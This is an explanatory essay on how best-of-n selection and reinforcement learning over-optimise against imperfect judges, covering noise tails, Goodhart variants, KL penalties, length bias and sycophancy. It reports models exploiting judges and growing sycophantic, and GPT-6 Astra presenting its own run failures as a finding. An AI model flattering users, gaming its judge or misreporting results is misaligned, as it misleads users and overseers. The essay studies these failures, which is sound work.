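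Gui and colleagues prove the general version for any bounded R. Let λ be the rate at which the logarithm of the noise density falls for very large errors. The frequency of each true value r at the top of the ranking is its frequency among the base model's samples multiplied by e^(λr), rescaled so that the frequencies add up to one. If λ is infinite, as for normal noise, only the best value is left. If λ is positive and finite, the mix shifts towards good answers by a limited amount. If λ is zero, the mix is the same as before selection. They also find that V(n) can't fall, whatever the distribution of R, if the logarithm of the noise density is concave (a curve that never bends upwards), as it is for normal and Laplace noise. For any other noise, there is some task with two possible true values on which the calibration curve falls somewhere.

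A more accurate judge can still over-optimise if its errors are heavy-tailed. In simulations with R spread evenly over a range, Gui and colleagues varied the correlation between score and true value from 0.5 to 0.95. When the noise followed a t-distribution with between 2.5 and 6 degrees of freedom, V(n) had fallen clearly from its peak by n = 512 at every correlation, though less at the higher ones. With 30 degrees of freedom, V(n) was still rising at n = 512, even though the theorem guarantees an eventual fall. A tester with 512 samples per prompt could not have distinguished that judge from one with normal noise. Mixing a tiny share of heavy-tailed errors into normal noise similarly delays V(n)'s eventual return to the base average.

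Gui and colleagues suggest checking the tail of the noise using the scores of answers known to be bad. A tester plots the logarithm of the share of these answers that score above each threshold, against the threshold. If the noise is close to normal, the line gets steeper as scores rise. If it is close to Laplace, the line is straight, and if it is heavy-tailed, the line flattens out. The check is sensible, but it needs enough bad answers with extreme scores, which are scarce in any pool of ordinary size.

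### Noise that is widest for bad answers

Normally distributed noise is harmless in these results because it is equally wide for every answer. If the noise instead has a standard deviation of 1 for right answers and 2 for wrong ones, right answers still score one point higher on average, and the judge still ranks a right answer above a wrong one in 67% of pairs. But to score 4, a wrong answer needs an error of two standard deviations and a right answer needs three, so only 14% of the answers that score 4 are right.

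| n | 1 | 3 | 9 | 16 | 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Winner is right | 50% | 59% | 49% | 40% | 16% |

From n = 9 onwards, picking an answer at random would give better results. Selection here approaches the worst possible result, whereas with heavy-tailed noise that is independent of R it would only eventually become useless.

Gui and colleagues prove that, as n grows, V(n) approaches the true value with the widest noise, provided there is only one such value. The logarithm of the normal density at score s contains the term −s²/(2σ²), where σ is the width of the noise. The true value contributes a term that grows only in proportion to s, so a difference in width outweighs any difference in quality once s is large enough. In their simulations with noise that was widest for the worst answers, V(n) fell clearly in four of six settings, and in the worst it ended below random choice. One of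 the judges that failed ranked 83% of pairs correctly. When the noise was widest for the best answers, V(n) was highest at n = 512 in all six settings.

An answer can usually be wrong in more ways than it can be right, so judges may well score wrong answers less consistently. A tester can check this by comparing the spread of scores among right answers with the spread among wrong answers to the same prompts.

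### Heavy tails under a KL penalty

Reinforcement learning can exploit a heavy tail with far less KL divergence from the base model than best-of-n needs. Developers usually subtract a penalty proportional to this divergence from the score, hoping to keep the trained model where the judge is reliable. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) prove in *Catastrophic Goodhart* that the penalty can fail completely if the judge's scores for the base model's outputs have a heavy tail.

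Their construction is easy to follow with numbers. Suppose the base model's answers score above t with probability 1/t³. Now train the model to give answers that score above 1,000 one time in a hundred, and otherwise to answer as before. Its average score rises by about 10 points or more, and the KL divergence is about 0.15 nats. If it instead gives answers that score above a million once in 100,000 times, the average again rises by about 10 points or more, but the KL divergence is only 0.0003 nats. By going further into the tail, the model can have as high an average score as one likes for as small a penalty as one likes. Almost all its answers are the same as before, so its average true value hardly changes, unless true value has a heavy tail as well. (Because of the factor-n limit, best-of-n would need at least ten million samples per prompt for the first step alone.)

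Kwa and colleagues prove that such a model exists, but not that training would find it. They think a fixed penalty would more likely let both the score and the divergence grow, possibly with gains in true value. They worry more about a common alternative, in which the developer adjusts the penalty to hold the divergence near a target. A model that already has a very high average score can then gain most by making its rare exploits more extreme and letting its other answers get worse.

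The result reverses if the error and the true value are independent and both have light tails. Weakening the penalty then lets the average true value rise without limit, provided the true value itself has no upper limit. Kwa and colleagues prove the same contrast for a threshold filter, under slightly stronger conditions. As the cut-off rises, the average true value of the samples that pass returns to the base average if the error is heavy-tailed and the true value has a much lighter tail, but rises without limit if the error is light-tailed.

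To find out which case applies in practice, Kwa and colleagues examined two open reward models. The first, built on the 1.4-billion-parameter Pythia model, gave scores that looked approximately normal to 30,000 sequences of random tokens. The second, Starling 7B-alpha, gave approximately normal scores to 16,000 texts written by a Llama chat model. Its scores for random tokens were ambiguous, since they had a heavier tail than a normal distribution and one plot contained an outlier. Kwa and colleagues also used an automated search for token sequences that Starling would overrate. Producing the best of these one time in a hundred would raise a model's average score by only about 0.02 and require 13 nats of KL divergence, so the search did not find an efficient exploit.

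They conclude, reasonably, that the reward models are consistent with light-tailed error, but the evidence is weaker than it may look. They measured the distribution of scores and inferred the distribution of errors from it. With 16,000 samples, they had little data beyond the top ten-thousandth of the ranking, and the search covered only a tiny fraction of the possible sequences. Both reward models are also old and small by current standards.

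### Weak, strong and benign forms

El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) reached much the same division by studying a threshold filter in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*. They look at how the correlation between measure and goal changes among the samples that pass as the filter becomes stricter. They call the result weak Goodhart if the correlation falls to zero and strong Goodhart if it becomes negative.

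Score and true value can be negatively correlated among the samples that pass a high cut-off, even when the noise is independent of the goal. Worse samples need larger errors to pass, and with power-law noise, the larger the error needed, the more it tends to overshoot. If the density of the noise falls as x^(−β), a sample with true value g that passes a high cut-off m exceeds it by (m − g)/(β − 2) on average, so the highest scores tend to belong to the worse samples.

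From this case, El-Mhamdi and Hoang derive a rule of thumb for how strict a filter can safely be. If the correlation between measure and goal is ρ, the filter should keep at least a fraction √(1/ρ² − 1) of the samples. With a correlation of 0.9, it could discard only about half of them, and keeping only the top 1% would require a correlation of 0.99995. The rule is far too strict for normal noise, where a judge with a correlation of 0.71 keeps selecting better answers as n grows. Correlation alone doesn't show which kind of noise a judge has, so it can't determine a safe cut-off. Heavy-tailed noise isn't always a problem either. If the goal also follows a power law, with a heavier tail than the noise, El-Mhamdi and Hoang show that the correlation among the samples kept approaches 1, because extreme scores then come mostly from samples that really are extremely good.

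*The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (Majka and El-Mhamdi, 2025) defines the forms mainly by what happens to the goal. In the benign form, the correlation falls to zero but the goal still approaches its maximum. In the weak form, the goal stays below some level short of its maximum, and in the strong form it falls to its minimum. The paper uses "no Goodhart" only when the measure remains informative and the goal approaches its maximum. When R is bounded, the two sets of definitions give different names to the same behaviour.

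| Noise | V(n) for large n | El-Mhamdi and Hoang | Majka and El-Mhamdi |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | Approaches the best value | Weak | Benign |
| Laplace | Levels off | Weak | Weak |
| Heavy-tailed | Returns to the base average | Strong | Weak |
| Normal, widest for the worst answers | Approaches the worst value | Strong | Strong |

The disagreement over heavy-tailed noise matters most, because "weak" in the later paper includes cases of over-optimisation as well as lag.

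### Dropping independence

Majka and El-Mhamdi also ask what happens when the error depends on the true value. If the two are jointly normal with covariance C, the shrinkage factor becomes

(Var(R) + C) / (Var(R) + Var(noise) + 2C).

The numerator is the covariance between true value and score. If the judge's scores correlate positively, however weakly, with true value overall, the factor is positive and the same at every score, so more samples always help. Correlated errors alone are therefore not enough to make V(n) start falling as n grows.

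Outside the normal model, dependence can be much more harmful. Majka and El-Mhamdi construct a case in which the goal has an average of 1 and a minimum of 0, and worse samples tend to have larger errors. As the cut-off rises, the average goal of the samples that pass falls towards 0. They report that it falls faster when the noise has a lighter tail, but this is because they measure selection by the cut-off score, and fewer samples pass a given cut-off when the tail is lighter. For a high enough cut-off, the average goal of the samples that pass is about equal to the fraction that pass, whatever the tail, so two filters that keep the same fraction reduce the average goal by about the same amount.

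El-Mhamdi and Hoang had already described a worst case in which the noise averages zero and has the same variance at every level of the goal. Only the thickness of its tail varies, and it is thickest for the worst samples. They showed that the average goal value of the selected samples then falls without limit. A tester who compared the mean and variance of the judge's errors on good and bad answers would find no difference.

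Kwa and colleagues give a simpler example, in which true value is normal with a variance of 1, and the noise is normal with a variance of 4 when true value is between −1 and 1 and absent otherwise. As the cut-off score rises, the average true value approaches 1, not 0 as they state, because a better answer within the noisy band needs a smaller error to reach the same score. But in practice, selecting for higher scores can still lower true value. The average is about 0.9 for answers that score 1.8 and about 0.3 for those that score 4. It rises above 0.5 again only at scores above about 8.5, which about 13 samples in a million would reach.

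Kwa and colleagues suspect that error and true value are dependent in real reward models too. Gao and colleagues found that true value fell under strong optimisation against small reward models. Independent, light-tailed errors shouldn't cause this, yet the reward models that Kwa and colleagues tested looked light-tailed. They favour the explanation that answers with large errors also have features that make them bad. They allow that the OpenAI reward models that Gao and colleagues used may instead have had heavier tails than the open ones.

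When answers are either right or wrong, a tester doesn't need to assume independence. Gui and colleagues point out that the odds that an answer with score s is right always equal the base model's odds multiplied by a ratio, the density of right answers' scores at s divided by the density of wrong answers' scores at s. If this ratio is below 1 at the highest scores, picking the top-scored of n samples will do worse than picking at random once n is large enough, whatever causes the judge's errors.

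## Rare samples that the judge scores wrongly

A judge can score almost every answer correctly and still make best-of-n fail, if the few answers it gets wrong are the ones it ranks highest. This is extremal Goodhart, the variant of Goodhart's law in which selection reaches cases where the usual relation between measure and goal no longer holds. Manheim and Garrabrant distinguish two forms of it.

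One reason a judge may score rare samples wrongly is that its measure is too simple. A straight line may fit a curved relationship well over the observed range but badly at the extreme values that selection favours. Suppose some feature x of the answers follows a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. An answer's true value is x − 0.2x², but the judge has learned only that more x is better, so its score is S = x. Over all samples, score and true value correlate at 0.96. However, true value is highest at x = 2.5, which only 0.6% of samples exceed. V(n), the expected true value of the highest-scoring of n samples, therefore rises to about 1.21 near n = 100, then falls to 1.12 at n = 1,000 and 0.87 at n = 10,000.

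The other is a change of regime, where the measure is right for ordinary cases but a different relation holds beyond some boundary. Manheim and Garrabrant's example is a wind gauge that reads too low once the wind exceeds what the instrument was built for. A rule that predicts damage from the gauge's readings will fail at the top of its range, however well it fits ordinary winds. A more flexible model can correct an oversimplified measure if the data show some of the curvature, but it can't learn what happens beyond a boundary from data that all come from one side.

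### Ordinary samples and unusual winners

Best-of-n can still run into these problems through rare samples that the judge scores wrongly. Reinforcement learning can push a model towards outputs that the base model would never write, whereas best-of-n only returns samples from the base model. A judge trained on that model's answers should therefore score most of the samples accurately, but best-of-n can select the exceptions.

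The factor-n limit partly supports this objection, since extremely rare answers remain very unlikely to be selected. But selection still favours unusual samples. At n = 1,000, 63% of winners come from the top 0.1% of the judge's ranking. If the judge learned from 10,000 comparisons between pairs of the base model's answers, only about 20 of those 20,000 answers would be in that top 0.1%. Only one pair in a million would compare two of them, so the data would almost certainly contain no such pair.

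Training also tends to leave the judge's rare errors in place. If the judge overrated a common kind of bad answer, people would reject that kind in the comparisons, and training would lower its score. But training doesn't correct the score of a kind of bad answer that is too rare to appear in the comparisons.

### A judge that is right on 99.9% of samples

For a given prompt, 10% of the base model's answers might be good, 89.9% bad, and 0.1% worthless but given the top score by the judge. In this example, the judge always ranks good answers above bad ones, and a good answer counts as 1 and any other as 0.

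Best-of-n returns a good answer if the n samples include at least one good answer and no worthless one. The chance of drawing no worthless answer is 0.999^n. Subtracting the chance that all n samples are bad gives

V(n) = 0.999^n − 0.899^n.

| n | 1 | 4 | 16 | 44 | 100 | 1,000 | 3,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| V(n) | 0.10 | 0.34 | 0.80 | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.37 | 0.05 |

V(n) peaks at n = 44. The 45th sample helps if the first 44 are all bad and it is good, which has probability 0.092%. It does harm if the current winner is good and the new sample is worthless, which has probability 0.095%. Harm remains more likely than help for every later sample, and from n = 2,302 onwards a random answer would be better on average than the selected one. As n grows, V(n) goes to zero, whereas with heavy-tailed noise independent of quality it would return to the base average.

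The judge is right on 99.9% of samples throughout. It also correctly ranks 99.9% of the pairs that contain one good answer. A tester who labelled 1,000 random answers would have a 37% chance of finding no worthless ones, but best-of-1,000 selection would return a worthless answer 63% of the time.

Making the fault ten times rarer moves the peak only from n = 44 to n = 66, because by then the samples nearly always include a good answer and more samples add little. But the damage takes about ten times as many samples to develop, so V(1,000) is 0.90 instead of 0.37. As a rule of thumb, a fault of this kind becomes serious as n approaches one divided by its frequency.

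The harm from overrated answers depends as much on their true quality as on their position in the ranking. *Chasing the Tail* (2025) argues that over-optimisation in reinforcement learning comes mainly from errors about the best answers. In one of its cases, the judge ranks everything correctly except the best fraction c, which it ranks in reverse order. This would be a mild fault for best-of-n. If true values are spread evenly from 0 to 1 and c is 10%, V(n) peaks at about 0.93 and then settles at 0.9, because the judge's top-ranked answers all belong to the best tenth. The 0.1% fault is severe because the judge ranks some of the worst answers highest.

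The overrated answers needn't form a separate group with a special feature, as the case of normal noise that is widest for wrong answers showed. For that case, *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems* (2026) estimates when the highest wrong score catches up with the highest right one:

n ≈ exp( (lead of right answers)² / (2 × (difference in standard deviations)²) ).

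The lead is the difference between the two average scores. With a lead of one point and standard deviations of 1 for right answers and 1.2 for wrong ones, the formula gives about 270,000, so the difference in spread would do no visible harm at ordinary values of n. The paper offers the formula as a rough scale, and its errors can be large. In this case, the two upper tails become equal only at a score that one answer in 3.5 million exceeds. With the earlier example's standard deviations of 1 and 2, the formula gives less than 2, although selection was still beneficial at n = 3.

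### Coverage and the judge's average error

The 0.1% example specifies exactly which answers the judge overrates, but a developer is more likely to have only an estimate of the judge's average error. Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, prove limits on how much best-of-n can lose in that situation. They measure the loss against a comparator, a hypothetical better model whose average true value the developer would like to match. Scores and true values both run from 0 to 1 here.

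Their measure of coverage compares how often the comparator and the base model give each answer:

C = the average, over the comparator's answers, of P(comparator gives it) / P(base model gives it).

A large C means poor coverage. In the 0.1% example, a comparator that produces only the base model's good answers, in their original proportions, produces each one ten times as often as the base model does, so C = 10.

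The judge's mean squared error, ε², is the average of (S − R)² over the base model's answers. If the judge in the example gives 1 to worthless answers, just under 1 to good ones and 0 to bad ones, ε² is about 0.001.

Leaving out constants and a logarithmic factor, Huang and colleagues show that for n somewhat larger than C,

loss ≤ C/n + √(n·ε²).

The C/n term accounts for good answers that the samples miss. Best-of-n can make an answer at most n times as likely, so it can't fully imitate a comparator that raises some answers' probability by a larger factor. The comparator's factor averages C over its own answers, so it can exceed n for at most a fraction C/n of them.

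The other term allows for errors in the winner's score. Selection multiplies the likelihood of an answer at quantile u by n·u^(n−1). The square of this factor, averaged over the base model's answers, is n²/(2n−1), which is at most n. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the average size of the error among winners is therefore at most √(n·ε²). In the example, this limit is 0.21 at n = 44 and 1 at n = 1,000, while the actual losses from worthless answers are 0.04 and 0.63.

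Increasing n shrinks one term and enlarges the other. The best compromise is an n proportional to (C/ε)^(2/3), which limits the loss to something proportional to (C·ε²)^(1/3). The constants are unspecified, so a developer can't use this to calculate how many samples to draw. But cutting ε to a tenth allows about 4.6 times as many samples and reduces the limit on the loss by the same factor.

The result is better if the comparator favours no answer by more than some factor K. The C/n term then becomes e^(−n/K), which shrinks much faster, and with a well-chosen n the loss is roughly √(K·ε²). Tasks with only right and wrong answers fit this case, because a comparator can favour all the right answers equally. In the 0.1% example, K is 10 and n is 44, so the term is e^(−4.4), or 0.012, which is close to the actual 0.009 chance that all 44 samples are bad.

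### Why a small average error is not enough

Suppose the judge overrates one class of answers by Δ, enough to put them at the top, and makes no other mistakes. If the class has probability p, the judge's mean squared error is ε² = p·Δ², so Δ = ε/√p. For the same ε, a rarer class can be overrated by more.

When p is well below 1/n, best-of-n returns an answer from this class with probability about n·p. The loss is then about n·p·Δ, or n·ε·√p, which increases with p. When p is well above 1/n, the samples nearly always include such an answer, so the loss is about Δ, or ε/√p, which decreases with p. The loss is therefore largest when p is about 1/n, where it is about ε·√n. A small average error doesn't rule this out, because an event of probability 1/n contributes little to the average, but selection can make it up to n times as likely.

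Huang and colleagues turn this into a lower bound using a task with three possible answers. For n = 100 and ε = 0.05, one answer has a probability of 1/200, a true value of 0.5 and the highest score, 1. The judge's error on this answer accounts for only half of the permitted mean squared error. The answer appears among 100 samples 39% of the time, and best-of-100 then picks it instead of an answer with a true value of 1. The average loss is therefore about 0.2. A similar task exists for every n, with a loss proportional to √(n·ε²) until the loss reaches its maximum.

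When the budget is small, the sample can instead miss answers that contribute noticeably to the comparator's value. This happens in another construction, where answers become a quarter as likely under the base model at each step along a list, but only half as likely under the comparator. Huang and colleagues combine the two arguments to show that, for any n, there is a task with good coverage on which best-of-n loses at least about ε^(2/3).

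No method of choosing among samples can guarantee a loss smaller than a quarter of √(C·ε²). This lower bound is proportional to ε. With ε = 0.01, and ignoring constants and coverage, the lower bound is of order 0.01, while best-of-n's limit is of order 0.05. Even at the n that best balances the two terms, best-of-n can therefore have a larger loss than necessary. Huang and colleagues also give a more conservative algorithm that achieves the lower bound.

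The task in the lower bound depends on n, so the bound does not prove that every n does badly on the same task. It applies to a developer who sets n using only C and ε, but one who labels some answers and measures V(n) may find an n that does better on the task at hand.

These are also worst cases, and real judges may do better. Huang and colleagues plotted the scores that four reward models gave to answers from Gemma-2-2B, a small model, on one school arithmetic question. They drew about 20,000 answers per question in their experiments. ArmoRM, the best of the four, gave its highest score to a right answer, so it would have picked a right answer with a large enough n. They conclude that their assumptions can be too pessimistic. But one question is weak evidence, and 20,000 samples would probably miss a fault that occurs once in a million samples.

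Evidence from robotics is less comforting. *CriticHack* (2026), which studies judges that watch robots at work, describes a success detector for a drawer task that reported success in a larger share of the runs where the robot handled the wrong object than of the successful runs. It also cites a 2025 result by Fluri and colleagues that low prediction error doesn't guarantee low loss after optimisation.

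### Win rate instead of expected value

Sriraman and Block (2026), in *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment*, object to how this analysis measures both error and loss. Doubling all of a judge's scores changes its squared error but not which answer wins. If a reward model learned only from comparisons, nobody observed the true numerical values against which its error is measured.

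They replace expected value with the win rate, the probability that the selected answer is truly better than a random answer from the base model, counting a tie as half a win. They measure the judge's error with the pairwise error, the rate at which the judge wrongly ranks two random answers from the base model. A mistake about whether the two answers tie counts as half an error.

A low pairwise error does not guarantee a low squared error, or vice versa. A judge whose scores are always three times the true value has no pairwise error but may have a large squared error. If most answers are almost equally good, tiny errors in their scores can reverse the order of many pairs.

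Up to constants, Sriraman and Block show that

loss in win rate ≤ n·e·log(1/e) + the comparator's unreachable share,

where e is the pairwise error. The unreachable share is the part of the comparator's behaviour that selection can't reproduce if it may make each answer at most n/log(1/e) times as likely. They also prove that no method can guarantee a better balance between these two kinds of loss, apart from the logarithmic factor. With a well-chosen n, best-of-n is therefore close to optimal for win rate. This is a kinder verdict than that of Huang and colleagues, though the two don't contradict each other. For answers that are simply right or wrong, win rate is expected value on a different scale, and both analyses find a well-tuned best-of-n close to optimal.

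The difference appears when a few answers are worth far more than the rest. Suppose one answer in 1,000 is worth 100 and the others are worth between 0 and 1. A model that always gives an answer worth 100 has a win rate of 99.95%, while one that always gives the best of the others has a win rate of 99.9%, although its answers are worth a hundredth as much. Sriraman and Block explain that the earlier lower bounds depend on rare answers of high value, which barely affect the win rate.

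Rare disasters barely affect win rate, because an answer can't do worse than lose every comparison. If 1% of the selected answers are disastrous, they reduce the win rate by at most one percentage point. Win rate suits a chat assistant whose developer has only people's preferences to judge by, but it is a poor guide when one excellent proof or one dangerous piece of advice matters more than many small differences in style.

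Sriraman and Block show that a small pairwise error can't limit the loss in expected value if true value has no upper limit. In their construction, the judge gives the same top score to, say, 1% of all answers, but a tenth of those are worthless, and the pairwise error is only about 0.001. Because the judge's scores don't distinguish the worthless answers from the valuable ones, every selection method loses at least 10% of the comparator's value on some version of the task. Raising the value of the good answers increases this loss without limit.

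Over-optimisation can still occur under either objective, because a judge that scores most samples accurately may misjudge the ones it selects. In the 0.1% example, a good answer has a win rate of 95% and any other answer 45%. The win rate of best-of-n reaches 92% at n = 44, drops to 63% at n = 1,000 and approaches 45% as n grows further, which is worse than the 50% of an unselected answer. At n = 1,000, the pairwise error of 0.0011 multiplied by n exceeds 1, so the bound no longer guarantees anything. Sriraman and Block propose a variant of best-of-n that avoids this decline.

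Many evaluations measure the win rate against a stronger model's answers instead of the base model's. Sriraman and Block extend their bound to this case by multiplying the error term by L, the largest ratio between the stronger model's probability of giving an answer and the base model's probability of giving the same answer. If the stronger model often writes answers that the base model almost never would, L is very large and the bound is too loose to be useful.

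Even against the base model, the guarantee holds only for small n with real judges. The reward models that Modrzejewski and Radzikowski trained ranked about 76% of pairs correctly, which suggests a pairwise error of around 0.24, and n × 0.24 exceeds 1 at n = 5. Yet in one of Gui and colleagues' tests with an ordinary reward model, accuracy kept rising until n = 64. Most of a real judge's errors must therefore do less harm than the worst case allows, either because they occur among lower-ranked answers or because they confuse answers of similar quality.

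## Misleading features and samples aimed at the judge

Some of a judge's errors follow a pattern. If a judge relies on a feature that usually accompanies quality but doesn't produce it, the judge will overrate every answer that has more of the feature than its quality warrants. Length is the standard example. Informative answers tend to be long, so when people prefer informative answers, the longer answer in a pair wins more often, and a reward model can partly fit their choices by rewarding length.

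The causal variant of Goodhart's law applies here. Length and quality are correlated because informativeness increases both. Padding an answer makes it longer without adding information, so the judge's score rises while the answer's quality stays the same, or falls because there is more to read.

### Choosing long answers and writing longer ones

Manheim and Garrabrant apply the causal variant of Goodhart's law only to interventions, in which someone changes the system instead of picking from its outputs. In one of their examples, a teacher alters students' grades, which doesn't improve learning and makes the grades useless as a measure of it. By their definitions, picking among finished samples can cause only regressional and extremal effects, even if the person picking is wrong about what causes what.

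Gao and colleagues use the label "causal Goodhart" more broadly, for any selection by a reward model that has learned to reward length. They treat regressional Goodhart as a special case, since random noise also raises the score without raising quality, and they expect the two to look much alike in experiments.

To compare selection with intervention, suppose an answer's true value is its informativeness, which is normally distributed with variance 1. Its length is its informativeness plus independent wordiness with the same variance, and the judge scores by length alone. This is mathematically the same as the equal-variance model of random error, so the same results apply. The longest of 16 samples is 2.5 units longer than average, and informativeness accounts for half of that. But if a developer trains the model to add 2.5 units of wordiness to every answer, scores rise by the same amount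 but informativeness doesn't change.

| | Change in score | Change in true value if length is harmless | Change in true value if each unit of length costs 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best-of-16 | +2.5 | +1.25 | +0.50 |
| Training the model to pad every answer | +2.5 | 0 | −0.75 |

With a modest cost for the reader's time, the same judge is useful for selection and harmful for training.

The two papers therefore disagree about a word more than about best-of-n, since Manheim and Garrabrant also say that a mistake about causes produces regressional or extremal effects under selection. But Gao and colleagues describe the result as longer answers that are no better, which in this example is true of the padded answers and false of the selected ones. The narrower definition is more useful, because it warns a developer that a good V(n) curve doesn't show what would happen if the model were trained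 against the same judge. (Training on selected samples falls somewhere between, since the model may copy the winners' length more readily than their content.)

Choosing longer answers also selects for informativeness only if the samples differ in how informative they are. A judge may learn to prefer length if it is trained on comparisons between several models and the better-informed models wrote longer answers. But one model's samples for a single prompt may all contain much the same information and differ only in phrasing. The longest is then no better than the rest, so V(n) is flat, or falls if extra length makes answers worse. Manheim and Garrabrant point out that the measure and the goal are uncorrelated once their shared cause is fixed, and they liken this case to extremal Goodhart.

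Improving the base model can weaken a judge in the same way. If training makes all the answers more informative and cuts the variance of informativeness to a quarter, wordiness accounts for most of the remaining differences in length, and the gain from best-of-16 drops from 1.25 to about 0.4. In a similar example from Manheim and Garrabrant, a teacher trains general test-taking skills, and students' scores on two different tests are then likely to be less closely correlated.

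Gao and colleagues discuss length as a thought experiment and did not measure its effect. They mention that in other experiments in the same setting, optimised models wrote very long answers even when people would have preferred short ones. Intervening on length would produce this result, but we can't tell from it how much of a best-of-n winner's lead comes from length. The top-ranked wrong answer about laundry is a best-of-n case in which style seems to have misled the judge, but it is a single example.

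### Sycophancy

The evidence is better for sycophancy, which means flattering users or agreeing with them even when they are wrong. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) first examined the human preferences that judges learn from. They had GPT-4 compare 15,000 pairs of answers from Anthropic's helpfulness data on 23 features, and used these comparisons to predict which answers people had chosen. The predictions were right for 71.3% of held-out pairs, about as often as those of a 52-billion-parameter reward model trained on the same data. Other things being equal, people somewhat preferred answers that matched the user's beliefs, and such agreement was consistently one of the most predictive features. They also preferred truthful answers. No single feature changed the chance of being preferred by more than about six percentage points.

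Selection can amplify a preference of that size. In the Bradley–Terry model, a 56% preference corresponds to a score difference of 0.24. Suppose that half the samples agree with a user's mistake, that agreeing adds 0.24 to the score, and that scores are otherwise normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1. Then 64% of winners agree with the mistake when the judge picks from 64 samples, and 69% when it picks from 1,000. A real judge may also reward truthfulness, which would favour samples that don't agree with the mistake, so only an experiment can show which effect is larger.

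Sharma and colleagues ran one with the reward model used to train Claude 2. For each prompt, they drew 32 answers from a version of Claude 1.3 trained only to be helpful, and let the reward model choose from between 1 and 32 of them. They compared it with a less sycophantic judge, which was the same reward model with a request for truthful answers, and an assistant's agreement to give them, placed before each conversation. They measured three kinds of sycophancy:

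- feedback on an argument that shifts with the user's opinion of it
- factual answers that shift towards what the user believes
- analyses of a poem that repeat the user's mistake about who wrote it.

The ordinary judge consistently selected more sycophantic answers than the modified one. Its selections still showed less of the second and third kinds of sycophancy than unselected answers did, at least up to n = 32, so for those two kinds the judge's bias towards agreement reduced the benefit of selection without cancelling it.

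During Claude 2's reinforcement learning against this reward model, its feedback became more sycophantic and it repeated more of the users' mistakes about poems. Selection had reduced this repetition, the third kind of sycophancy, so on that measure selection helped while training did harm, as in the padding example. But the comparison is imperfect because the two experiments started from different models and the training used its own mix of prompts.

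In a further test, users stated one of 266 common misconceptions and asked for a comment. The judge preferred a persuasive answer that agreed with the user over a bare correction 95% of the time. This figure overstates the judge's bias towards agreement, since the bare corrections explained nothing and the judge may have rewarded detail. When the correction came with an explanation, the judge usually preferred it, although on the hardest misconceptions it chose the agreeing answer 45% of the time. This comparison still favoured the agreeing answers, because each was the one another reward model had scored highest out of 4,096. Crowd workers without internet access also chose the truthful answer less reliably as the misconceptions got harder, so collecting more labels of the same kind might not correct the judge.

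Sharma and colleagues drew 4,096 answers per misconception from a model prompted to be sycophantic. On the hardest misconceptions, the answer picked by the Claude 2 reward model was sycophantic about 75% of the time. An oracle that always picks a truthful answer if there is one still returned a sycophantic answer about 25% of the time, because in those cases none of the 4,096 answers refuted the misconception. In the other 50 percentage points, the reward model picked a sycophantic answer even though a truthful one was available.

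*Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026) measured sycophancy at successive stages of training in the SmolLM3, OLMo and Tülu models. It concludes that sycophancy arises mainly in pretraining and in supervised fine-tuning, where a model learns from example answers, and that preference training plays a secondary role. A best-of-n pool may therefore contain many sycophantic answers before any judge is involved. However, the preference training in these models used DPO or a related method, which learns directly from pairs of answers without a separate judge, so the finding does not rule out a reward model that favours sycophantic answers.

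Researchers have also broadened what they count as sycophancy. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) describes SYCON Bench, which tests how quickly a model gives in to pressure over several turns, and ELEPHANT, which tests for excessive validation of the user's self-image. The selection experiments by Sharma and colleagues tested neither behaviour, so a judge that reduces factual sycophancy may still select flattering answers.

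### Judges that share the base model's mistakes

Sharma and colleagues ranked the misconceptions by how likely Claude 2 rated them to be true, so the judge was least reliable on the false claims that a closely related model rated most plausible. The crowd workers struggled with those claims too, so the claims may just have been hard, but the result is also what one would expect if a judge and a model tend to make the same mistakes.

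One problem that can arise when a judge is related to the model it grades is self-preference, a tendency to rate the model's own output above work by others that is equally good or better. It does most harm on tasks that people still do better than models. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on tasks from the research group Epoch AI, and none met the standard that Epoch expects of its employees.

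Self-preference does little harm in best-of-n if one model wrote all the samples. If the judge adds the same bonus to every score, the ranking doesn't change. The bonus matters when the pool mixes sources, for example when a threshold filter chooses between human-written examples and ones from the judge's own model. The filter will keep too many of the model's examples, and a developer who looks only at the scores will conclude that the model writes better than people do.

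Correlated error means that two models tend to be wrong about the same things. This can damage best-of-n even when all the samples come from one model. In an earlier round of tests, described by Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), in *We tried to automate Epoch*, GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on other models and allowed them too few tokens, so that 22% of the runs could not return an answer. It then reported these failures as a key finding about the models' abilities. If GPT-6 Astra had also graded the report, it might well have accepted the finding, because whatever led it to misread the failures as a writer could mislead it as a judge. (Hong and colleagues did not test this.)

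A judge from the same model family as the generator is more likely to catch a slip than a misconception. A slip, such as halving the wrong person's laundry in a word problem, occurs in only some samples, and a judge that can do the arithmetic can find it by checking. A misconception comes from what the model learned, so it affects many samples. A judge trained on similar data may have learned the same misconception, in which case it will mark it as correct and the right answer as an error.

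Suppose two judges each treat one false claim about a prompt as true and rank any answer that agrees with it first. One judge is unrelated to the base model, and its false claim appears in only 1% of the base model's samples. The other is related to the base model and shares its error, and that false claim appears in 30% of the samples.

| n | 1 | 4 | 16 | 64 | 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outside judge is misled | 1% | 4% | 15% | 47% | almost 100% |
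| Related judge is misled | 30% | 76% | almost 100% | almost 100% | almost 100% |

The related judge and the outside judge would appear equally reliable on a quiz about their beliefs, but at n = 4 the related judge returns a wrong answer 19 times as often. The outside judge's advantage shrinks as n grows, because a large enough pool will also contain the wrong answer it rates highest. Adding more judges helps only to the extent that their mistakes differ.

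Human labels can correct a misconception that the judge shares with the model it grades, provided the annotators recognise it. The misconception is common in the samples, so it will appear often in the comparisons, unlike the rare faults that training tends to miss. A general-purpose model that is only prompted to grade gets no such correction, so shared mistakes are a greater risk there.

### When samples can aim at a judge

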